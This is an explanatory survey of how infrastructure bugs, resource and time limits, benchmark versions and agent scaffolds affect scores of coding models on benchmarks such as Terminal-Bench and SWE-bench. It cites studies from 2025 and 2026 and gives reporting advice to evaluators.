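With a closed model, the developer usually runs the service and nobody else has the weights, so a fault can last for weeks before outsiders can distinguish it from chance. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, including NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

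Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) dates one bug in Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with a larger effect from August 29. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. At the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The routing was "sticky", so once a user's request went to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. One evaluation could therefore have avoided the misrouting while another, run on the same day with the same settings, was badly affected. Some of the faulty answers were programs with syntax errors.

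The spring 2026 changes were in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rather than in the models. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, and reversed this on April 7, as The Decoder reports. A caching bug appeared on March 26. According to Anthropic, an instruction added to the system prompt on April 16 to shorten answers hurt coding quality, and the company removed it four days later. The API was not affected. A benchmark score from Claude Code in those weeks may therefore be lower than the same model's score through the API, even if both reports give the same model name and date.

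Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. InfoQ (2026) adds that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt changes, and that many employees were not using the public builds of the program. A small drop is hard to detect even with a suitable benchmark. Single runs of Step 3.5 Flash on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a standard deviation of up to about 3.7 points. With that variation, a team would need about a dozen runs before a change and a dozen after it to distinguish a three-point drop from chance.

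### What evaluators can fix, record and check

The table adapts the reporting advice from Pape and colleagues, who distinguish between self-hosted engines, providers and routers.

| Where the model runs | What the evaluator can fix | What to record | What remains outside the evaluator's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | Engine version, container image, version of the weights and template, decoding settings | GPU, launch command, exact prompt tokens | Very little, though another team may have a different GPU |
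| One provider | Model identifier, all settings the API accepts | Provider, date, raw responses, any code that identifies the server's configuration | Engine, number format, hardware, batch size, updates |
| Router | The above, plus the choice of provider and whether the router may switch to another | The provider that answered each request, retries | The above, plus how the router translates the settings |

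Artificial Analysis provides a good example of what to publish for local runs. For its GLM-5.3-Flash reference, it lists the four GPUs, the SGLang version, the exact container image, the revision of the weights and the main launch settings. Pinning these versions takes little effort, but a pinned container also keeps any bad defaults. Evaluators should therefore set the repetition penalty to 1.0 explicitly, unless the model's developers recommend another value, and inspect the tokens of at least one prompt.

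Running part of the benchmark on transformers as well is a good further check, but a full run can be slow. On the H100, Pape and colleagues measured 13 tokens per second for Qwen3 Thinking 30B on transformers and 152 on SGLang. At those speeds, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes about 43 minutes on transformers and under four on SGLang. For the smaller models, the fastest engine was only about one and a half to three times as fast as transformers. A team should also choose its main engine before looking at any scores.

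For hosted models, the most useful practice is to repeat a small fixed set of tasks at the start and end of the evaluation, and again before comparing the result with a later one. Recording answer lengths also helps, since Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring services for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference. Failed requests need to be counted separately from wrong answers. OpenRouter users can restrict requests to one named provider, which removes variation between providers but not within them.

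These checks can show that a service has changed, but usually not why. For an open model, an evaluator can install the official weights and compare their output with the service's. A thorough comparison requires substantial hardware; Moonshot's full set of provider checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. For a closed model, no outside reference exists. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's platform for comparing language models, states that the platform's team cannot verify whether a proprietary API's response comes from the model alone or also involves routing, extra processing or tools. An evaluator of a closed model can date the score, keep the raw answers and repeat the test while the model is still available.

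## Memory, processor and time limits for coding agents, 2026

A hosted model generates text on the provider's machines, but a coding agent also needs a machine where it can install packages, compile programs and run tests. The evaluator decides how much memory, processor time and working time the agent gets on that machine. In 2026, several teams measured how much these limits change a score.

### Memory use during a coding task

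In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the memory use of Claude Code in 144 runs on tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of software engineering problems. The model was GLM-4.7-Flash in 111 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other 33. The team set no limits on the containers. The scaffold used about 185 MB throughout, and almost all the variation came from the programs the agent launched. Git commands needed an average of 13.5 MB, while installations and test runs could briefly push the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB. In the most extreme run, on a library for medical images, memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB and fell back within seconds.

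Evaluators can't easily predict an agent's peak memory use, which ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks and had almost no correlation with the length of the agent's conversation. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same tests at least three times in a row, and some of these repeats left up to 502 MB of memory occupied. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a memory limit that is high enough for the first test run may be too low for the fifth.

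### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

Anthropic runs Terminal-Bench on Kubernetes, a system for distributing containers over a group of machines. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* describes two settings for each resource. The request is the amount the system reserves for a container, and the limit is the most the container may use. A container can use more than its request, up to its limit, if the machine has spare capacity.

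A container that reaches its processor limit slows down, but its programs still finish unless the agent runs out of time. A program can't continue without the memory it needs, however, and when a container exceeds its memory limit, the operating system typically kills one of its processes.

Suppose a task specifies 2 GB of memory, and the agent's test suite needs 2.3 GB for one second. If the evaluator reserves 2 GB and sets the kill limit at 6 GB, the tests finish normally. If both settings are 2 GB, the operating system can kill the tests, even if the container was using only a tenth of its memory a moment earlier.

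An evaluator can accidentally make the memory request equal to the memory limit, because Kubernetes normally copies the limit into the request when a configuration specifies only the limit.

An attempt can continue after the operating system kills a process. If the system kills only the test process, the agent gets an error and can try something else. If it kills the container's main process, the container shuts down and the agent may lose all its work.

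### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0 of the benchmark, which has 89 command-line tasks, each with its own environment, tests and a human-written solution. Version 2.0 also recommends memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's cluster used these recommendations as both the request and the limit. Its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers briefly exceed their allowance.

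Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, software and tasks. It published the results in February 2026 in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. The table shows three of the settings.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
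| Exactly the specification (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, not statistically significant |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The 2-point increase in the middle row is inferred from the increases Anthropic reports, which are almost 4 points from three times the specification to no limit, and 6 points overall. Chance alone would often produce a 2-point difference (p = 0.40). Anthropic concludes that extra resources up to three times the specification make the benchmark more stable without making it easier. Its explanation is that most attempts that crashed under the strict limit were already on course to fail.

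The drop in infrastructure errors could also explain the higher score. These errors fell by 3.7 points between the first two rows. If half of the attempts that no longer hit such errors had succeeded, the score would have risen by about 1.9 points, which is close to the observed increase. The experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of this size from no effect.

As limits rose above three times the specification, errors fell by a further 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so more than 2 points must have come from attempts that would not have crashed under the lower limit. With more memory, agents could install large packages and run heavy test suites. Two tasks that improved considerably were `compile-compcert`, which involves building a C compiler, and `rstan-to-pystan`, which moves a statistical model from R to Python. The settings apparently increased processor capacity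 along with memory, so programs that finished sooner may account for part of the gain.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which Anthropic attributes to its tasks needing fewer resources. Anthropic varied only the memory there, and ran 227 problems ten times at each setting. With five times the baseline memory, the score was 1.54 percentage points higher, or about 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts.

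In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single pass over the benchmark had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points, even at temperature 0. A team that runs SWE-bench once per setting would therefore be unlikely to detect the memory effect. The 6-point effect on Terminal-Bench equals more than five of the 89 tasks, enough to change many places on a leaderboard.

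The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but its size varied. Anthropic saw similar trends in other companies' models but did not test them rigorously. It advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

### How a memory limit can favour one strategy

One Terminal-Bench task, `bn-fit-modify`, involves fitting a Bayesian network, which represents how several variables influence one another. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python data science packages, including pandas, networkx and scikit-learn. This works if the container has plenty of memory, but under a tight limit it runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

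Installing the standard packages and writing a leaner program can both solve the task, so a tight memory limit separates models by which method they try first. A model that tries the packages first fails, even if it could have written the leaner program. A programmer with an ordinary laptop would probably install the packages too. With generous limits, models using either method can pass, and the score no longer reflects the difference in memory use.

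### Defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0

Some of the resource specifications were too low. Task authors had based them on their own resource use, and for some tasks even the reference solution or the tests reached the limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of all 89 tasks for this and other defects.

Language-model agents collected user reports and records of earlier attempts, labeled suspected defects, drafted repairs, and reran the reference solutions. Terminal-Bench's maintainers decided which changes to accept, repaired 28 tasks, and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1 in May 2026. The accuracy figures in the paper imply that the agents flagged 35 tasks, including only 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired, so the agents could not have done this alone.

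The defects fall into three groups, and some tasks had more than one:

- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed.
- In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a package version or a website. (The official release notes count nine.)
- In eight tasks, the container's resources or settings could make a correct solution fail.

One task with a resource problem was `caffe-cifar-10`, in which the agent builds the Caffe machine-learning library. A build can run many compilation jobs in parallel, often one per processor core it detects, and every job needs memory. Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, had already found that these parallel builds ran out of memory, and fixed this by reducing the number of visible cores. A larger machine can therefore make a task harder if the container detects more cores but gets no more memory.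 Z.ai also installed a system package whose absence crashed Claude Code. Its environment fixes, which covered all 89 tasks, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues raised limits that were too tight, aiming for at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests need. This makes the task possible, but an agent that would eventually find the same solution can still run out of time or memory, because it may also read unfamiliar files, try a wrong approach or repeat the tests.

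### How much the repairs changed the scores

Buchanan and colleagues then tested 19 agents, each a combination of a scaffold and a model, on both versions. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy increased by "over 10 percentage points", but this is true only of the agents that gained most. The line that best fits all 19 results is

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

with both scores in percent. An agent with 60% on version 2.0 would therefore be expected to score 64.5% on version 2.1, an increase of 4.5 points. The changes in the tasks' pass rates give a similar figure. If scores on the 61 unrepaired tasks stayed the same, the average agent gained about 4.2 points.

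Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points, and rose three places. The two weakest agents, both scoring below 40%, lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so agents that rarely solve hard tasks had little to gain. The overall ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions (1 means an identical order).

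The next table shows how the average pass rate changed on eight of the repaired tasks.

| Task | What the maintainers changed | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| `caffe-cifar-10` | Instructions, environment, tests and all resource limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| `torch-tensor-parallelism` | Instructions and memory | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| `sam-cell-seg` | Instructions and tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
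| `crack-7z-hash` | Time and memory | 75.0% | 86.7% |
| `gpt2-codegolf` | Memory | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| `torch-pipeline-parallelism` | Memory | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| `overfull-hbox` | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The top four tasks and `polyglot-rust-c` account for 62.7% of the total change in the repaired tasks, counting both gains and losses. In all five, the instructions had not matched the tests, and agents often failed with valid solutions. The pass rate for `overfull-hbox` fell because a broken build in version 2.0 had allowed wrong answers to pass.

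Larger resource limits seem to have contributed little by themselves. The maintainers changed only the limits in `crack-7z-hash`, `gpt2-codegolf` and `torch-pipeline-parallelism`, and the gains on these three tasks together add less than 0.2 points to a score over 89 tasks. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 6-point effect, because Anthropic removed the limits from every task, while the repairs raised the limits of a few tasks to a workable minimum.

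### Time limits and slower scaffolds

Time limits had a much larger effect than memory in the tests by Buchanan and colleagues. Version 2.1 sets a separate limit for each task, and *A²E* (2026), a paper on a tool for auditing agents, gives the range as 10 to 200 minutes. More than half of the failed attempts in the study ended because the agent ran out of time. Timeouts caused 18% of failures with Google's Gemini CLI and 68% with Claude Code.

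These percentages exclude the roughly 27% of attempts that ended because of service interruptions, login errors, crashed containers and similar faults. They cover only attempts in which the agent passed, submitted a wrong solution or ran out of time.

Benchmarks differ in how they score agents that run out of time. Terminal-Bench grades whatever files the agent has left, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts it graded passed. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science competitions, marks a late run as a timeout even if the agent has already saved a submission. An agent that finishes its work but keeps running past the limit could therefore pass on Terminal-Bench and fail on TML-Bench.

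Buchanan and colleagues tested how much the time limits mattered by extending them up to 32-fold, which turned a 10-minute limit into 5 hours and 20 minutes. They compared Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, with Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that Terminal-Bench provides as a common baseline. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2. The longer limits closed most of this gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

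In an earlier abstract of the study, Buchanan, Linderman and Ré concluded that the gap between scaffolds came from working time rather than capability. This is reasonable, because the same models could solve nearly as many tasks with Terminus-2 when given longer to work. The faster scaffold is still more useful to a programmer waiting for a repair. The evidence also covers only a few OpenAI models, because running every agent with extended limits was too expensive.

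Extra time also affected models differently. Buchanan and colleagues measured pass@k, which they call coverage. GLM 5.1 and GPT-5.4 both reached high coverage, but GLM 5.1 needed much less time and fewer tokens than the other models. The smaller open models, including Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, solved many more tasks as the limits rose, but levelled off at lower coverage. A short limit therefore makes GLM 5.1 look better relative to GPT-5.4 than a long one does.

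A time limit also makes the score depend on the speed of the model's server. At 50 tokens per second, a model can write at most 30,000 tokens in 10 minutes, and at 150 tokens per second it can write 90,000. Time spent running commands reduces both figures. The time limit therefore acts as an output limit that changes with the load on the provider's machines. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day and suspects that changes in server speed are the cause, although it has not measured the effect. It suggests running public evaluations at several times and on several days.

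Changed time limits had already led to a dispute over a Terminal-Bench submission in September 2025. The submitting company had allowed 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a limit of 5 minutes. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company then reran the benchmark with the official limits and its agent again scored highest, so the extra time may have raised the agent's score but did not explain its first place.

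### Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its version numbers

Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced the old tasks with 74 harder ones and told agents how long they had. A contributor reports in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that some agents still failed because the time and resources were not enough for the work. This was hard to notice in any single task, since the agent might have failed through lack of ability or because the task was impossible within its limits.

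Version 4.0, released in August 2026, addressed the problem in all tasks at once. The team first ran them with far more time, memory and processor capacity than they were likely to need, then chose lower settings that did not affect the scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's February post, devised the method and ran the calibration. Every task now has an 8-hour time limit. The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, which left 66.

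According to Terminal-Bench, the strongest models now rarely or never run out of time. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still had trouble with both the time and output limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The team had not enabled its 128,000-token output setting, and relaxing the time limit had made the output limit a more important cause of failure.

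Old and new scores cannot be compared after the limits change, so the team adopted a version-numbering system from software development. They use each part of the number to indicate what to do with earlier results.

| Part of the version number | Typical changes | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0 to 4.0) | New tasks, different prompts or tools, new resource limits | Run the agents again |
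| Second (4.0 to 4.1) | Corrected tests | Grade the saved work again |
| Third (such as 4.1.0 to 4.1.1) | Documentation, fixed versions of outside packages | Keep the results |

The rules apply to each task separately. If an update changes the environment of only five tasks, agents are rerun on those five and their other results still count. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that the benchmark as a whole takes the largest version change among its tasks. The 8-hour limit applied to every task, so all of them had to be rerun.

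Regrading is possible because version 3.0 separated the agent's container from the one that runs the tests. At the end of an attempt, the harness saves the agent's files and copies them to the test container.

Deciding which category a change belongs to requires judgement. Pinning the version of an outside package belongs to the third category, where everyone keeps their old results. This is sensible if the package has not changed. If a new release has already broken the task, agents that ran before and after the break faced different problems, and their results should not share a leaderboard without a rerun.

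Version 4.1 followed, and by November 2026 the Terminal-Bench instructions for running the benchmark specified 4.1.0. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes the update as the same 66 tasks with new tests, which matches the rule for a second-digit change. Scores in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, which also lists results from later versions, suggest that the update had a small effect. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% on version 4.0 and 65.8% on version 4.1, a difference of about three successes in 330 with five attempts per task. The increase could come from regrading the same attempts or from a new run.

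Two scores on the same benchmark version are not necessarily comparable. On version 4.0, Artificial Analysis reports 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Snorkel AI lists 60.9%. The version fixes the tasks and their limits, but not the scaffold, the model's reasoning effort or the service that runs the model. Differences in any of these could explain the 6.3-point gap.

### Choosing between generous and tight limits

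Generous limits are better for measuring what an agent can solve. They also reduce the influence of server speed and brief memory spikes, which are poor indicators of the model's ability. But they give an agent that needs seven hours for a repair the same credit as one that needs ten minutes.

More time doesn't necessarily improve the work. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) tested coding agents that write mocks, simple stand-ins for parts of a program that developers use in tests. Far more of the agents' test code ran with longer time limits. But when the limit rose from 300 to 600 seconds, all three reported scores for how faithfully the Python mocks imitated the real code fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Some of the decline may be due to selection, because code that the agents could finish only with the longer limit was probably harder.

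Tight limits on time and memory, like tight token limits, make sense when they represent a real use. *AgentSLABench* (2026) gives each of its 16 tasks a budget based on production requirements and counts any run that exceeds it as a failure. An agent that finds substitutes for retail products gets 180 seconds and 8 GB of memory, because a shop would need the answer quickly. *TML-Bench* runs every competition with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, on the grounds that producing a quick first solution and improving it over time are different abilities. The limits in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were less justified, because they came from what each task's author happened to use.

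For a public comparison of models, generous limits are the better default, provided the evaluator also publishes how long each attempt took. Readers can then estimate the score under a shorter time limit by counting only the successes that finished within it. This slightly underestimates the score, because some attempts still running at the shorter limit would already have passed if graded then. Like replaying saved answers at lower token limits, this method is unreliable if the harness tells agents how long they have.

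The same calculation is less useful for memory. A record of peak use shows which attempts would have exceeded a lower limit, but not what the agent would have done next. After a failed installation on `bn-fit-modify`, one agent might give up and another might solve the task with the standard library. To find the score under a lower memory limit, a team has to run the agents again.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources for each task and a higher limit at which the task is killed, chosen so that scores at the two levels do not differ by more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers three times the specification a reasonable kill limit, and it expects other benchmarks to need a different multiple. This test can be too easy to pass if the calibration uses only a few attempts per task, because almost any two settings then appear to score the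 same. Benchmark developers should therefore state the smallest score difference that their calibration could have detected.

Reserving less memory per container than the kill limit saves money but can hurt reproducibility. A machine with 128 GB of memory can reserve 4 GB for each of 32 containers. If it reserves only 1 GB each and sets the kill limit at 4 GB, it can hold up to 128 containers, since most agents use little memory most of the time. But if about 27 containers reached 4 GB at once, the machine would run out of memory. Kubernetes would then probably remove containers that had exceeded their reserved amount, including some still below their kill limit.

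Whether an attempt is killed can then depend on what other agents on the machine are doing, much as a model's output can depend on the batch size. Memory spikes of one or two seconds are unlikely to overlap, but long compilations make overlap more likely. A team that needs a repeatable result can reserve the full 4 GB for every container, though most of it will be idle. A team that can't reserve that much can run fewer containers on each machine, log every kill, and repeat the attempts that were killed because the machine ran out of memory rather than because they exceeded the task's own limit.

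## How comparisons are controlled today

After setting memory and time limits, evaluators still have to decide whether to test all models with the same setup. Some give every model the same prompt, agent scaffold and budget, so that only the model varies. Others use the setup each model's developer recommends, because a common setup may suit one model better than another.

The choice of setup can decide the result. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds, ten times per combination. The scaffolds were nano-agent, a minimal one they wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview had been trained. The table shows two of the models at their recommended temperatures.

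| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

In each column, both models use the same scaffold. Devstral-2 solves twice as many tasks as the other model in the first column, and the two perform equally well in the second. Ten runs per combination rule out chance, but the experiment does not show why Devstral-2 did worse in R2E-Gym.

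### The case for one setup

A difference in score between two models comes from the models if both are run in the same setup and the difference is larger than chance would explain. When each model is run in its own scaffold, some of the difference may come from how well engineers built the scaffolds.

A common setup also leaves less room for picking favourable results. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists only the best-scoring scaffold for each model, so a model that many companies have submitted gets more chances at a high score. If nine scaffolds are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will on average be 2.2 points above their true level.

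Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), who work at the software company Tessl, list nine Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Position*. The scores range from 58.0% with Claude Code to 79.8% with a scaffold called ForgeCode, and they argue that such scores should be attributed to whole systems rather than to models. The 21.8-point range is far too wide to be chance, but it is a poor estimate of what a scaffold contributes, because different companies submitted the entries and some may have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark.

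Evaluators who want a common scaffold often choose mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool for running commands and does not manage its context. It has few features that could favour one model over another, and a reader can inspect all of it. It also seems to lower models' scores little, if at all. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared it with three fuller scaffolds, using four models and 58 chains of successive programming requests. None of the fuller scaffolds raised pass@1 for any model. In five of the 12 comparisons, the fuller scaffold scored lower and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

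This approach answers the question "Which model does better in this setup?" The answer may not hold in another one.

### The case for each developer's setup

Developers train a model with a particular template, temperature and set of tools. The temperature alone can reverse a ranking. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training for agent work. In R2E-Gym, it beat the original by 10.5 points when each model used its recommended temperature (34.4% against 23.9%). When both used temperature 0 (greedy decoding), it trailed by 3.1 points (19.2% against 22.3%). A team that required greedy decoding for repeatability would have concluded that the extra training made the model worse.

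Scaffolds can matter in the same way. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. Even a minimal scaffold may not be neutral. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a company that develops coding models, the training data for its models included agent records from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold that many evaluators treat as neutral. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote nano-agent so that none of the models they tested could have trained in it.

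Programmers also tend to use a model in a finished product. Anthropic reported 49% on SWE-bench Verified for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold optimised for that model. For example, the model sometimes got relative file paths wrong after changing directory, so Anthropic made the editing tool require absolute paths. Without that rule, some of these mistakes would have caused tasks to fail.

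Comparing models in the setups their developers recommend shows which complete product does better. The weakness of this method is that developers put unequal effort into scaffolds, and some have none to recommend. The products also change quickly. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, so a score can be out of date within a week.

Evaluators should treat the chat template and the recommended temperature as part of the model. They should treat the tasks, tests, computing resources and access to solutions as test conditions, and keep them the same for every model. The two sides disagree mainly about the scaffold and the budget, and this disagreement matters only as much as those affect scores.

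### Experiments that change only the scaffold

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted each task once, for 300 attempts in total, with a limit of 15 minutes each.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
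|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 and 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 and 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 and 1,547,000 |

The scaffolds differed by 2 points (one task) for Qwen and 8 points (four tasks) for MiniMax, and only the 8-point difference approached statistical significance. The paper's counts of solved tasks give slightly different rates, with a largest gap of 10 points. Vats and Golev gave the three scaffolds nearly identical system prompts, which may have made them behave more alike than they do in ordinary use.

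The study's best-known result, a 40-fold difference in token use between Goose and OpenCode, is probably an overestimate. Goose's total is about 13,000 tokens per attempt, or a little over 700 for each of some 18 turns. That is implausibly low for an agent that resends its history every turn, unless Goose counts tokens differently. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode report tokens in the same format, and their token use differs 1.4-fold for Qwen and 1.8-fold for MiniMax.

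A single run of each combination of model and scaffold cannot separate the scaffold's effect from ordinary variation between runs, so Liu and Han reran their combinations unchanged. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on 445 others. On the hard tasks, changing the scaffold changed the verdict on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model changed the verdict on 26%. On the larger set, eight of the 12 comparisons between scaffolds ruled out an effect of more than 5 points.

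One exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 14 percentage points more of the hard tasks in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han's counts for this model and HY4-Preview show how such a difference can affect a comparison. Each count is the number of successes in 90 attempts across two runs.

| Common scaffold | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | HY4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 41 | 50 |
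| Claude Code | 47 | 47 |
| OpenCode | 54 | 45 |

Three teams, each using a single scaffold for both models, could have reached three different conclusions. This pair of models is the most striking of 21 possible pairs, so chance has probably exaggerated the disagreement. On the 445 other tasks, DeepSeek's scores in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were less than 2 points apart.

The other large exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 70.1% in OpenCode on the larger set, 8 to 9 points below its scores in the other two scaffolds. When a response reached the output limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt. This happened in 34 OpenCode attempts, 33 of which failed. Liu and Han then repeated 73 affected tasks twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. With the higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That is six or seven more tasks per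 run, or about 1.5 points on the full set. The limit therefore seems to explain only part of the gap, and the increase was not statistically significant.

Scaffolds matter most when a model has little context space. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens and changed how one scaffold handled a full window. The new version shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself. The model solved 72 of 169 tasks with the new version, up from 43.

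Scores usually differ less between scaffolds when models have ample room to work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in three scaffolds on the repaired, 642-task version of SWE-Bench Pro. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored at least 95% in every scaffold, so their scores could not vary much.

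A poor connection to the benchmark can also lower a scaffold's score. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Evaluators should read the records of some failed attempts before attributing a large gap to the scaffold itself.

### Ranking systems and ranking models

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) was an early attempt to evaluate many agents in a common way. Kapoor and Stroebl built one evaluation harness and used it for 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The common harness removes many faults in how evaluators launch and grade agents, but the leaderboard still includes several different scaffolds.

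Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a later and larger set of HAL results to measure how far its rankings can be trusted. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. Across benchmarks, it was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, meaning a model in a given scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves. The same scores can therefore be reliable for choosing a system but unreliable for comparing models.

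Their formula explains why more tasks do not solve this:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models. T measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, S measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and R is the remaining variation. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the T and R terms in the denominator but leaves S/s unchanged. If S is half of M, the reliability of a benchmark with one scaffold cannot exceed 1/1.5 = 0.67, however many tasks it has. With four scaffolds, the limit is 0.89. On the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

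The formula is more convincing than the estimates for coding. HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified has results for 24 models in 26 combinations of model and scaffold, so only two models ran in both of its scaffolds. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one did. Results from two models provide very little evidence about whether a change of scaffold would reorder the other 22, so the estimates for these benchmarks must depend heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions.

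### Two laboratory reports

The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several partner institutions, compares a new model with five others. It gives its settings in unusual detail, and the coding settings differ between benchmarks.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the team ran the models in Claude Code, four times each. It multiplied the time limits by 12, capped at 12 hours, so a 10-minute limit became two hours. Sage scored 87.9%. On DeepSWE, another software engineering benchmark, all the models used mini-SWE-agent with its official configuration. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sage and three others used Claude Code, while Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenHands. The team therefore ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three different scaffolds across these benchmarks, but never in Codex, its own developer's scaffold.

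The report also has columns for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with scores from company announcements and public leaderboards. The team states that these scores came from other setups and leaves them out of its rankings. That is the right treatment, but a row copied from the table will not include the warning.

For the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, Poolside ran its two models in its own scaffold and averaged four runs. It took every competitor's score from an outside source, usually the developer's own announcement, and said it did this to avoid bias from its own evaluation setup. This protects competitors from a badly configured test, but the comparison holds almost nothing constant between the models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, each Laguna attempt had 32 processors and 48 GB of memory, compared with 2 processors and 8 GB on the other benchmarks. Poolside also repaired some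 of the task containers.

| Comparison | What differed besides the model | What the scores support |
|---|---|---|
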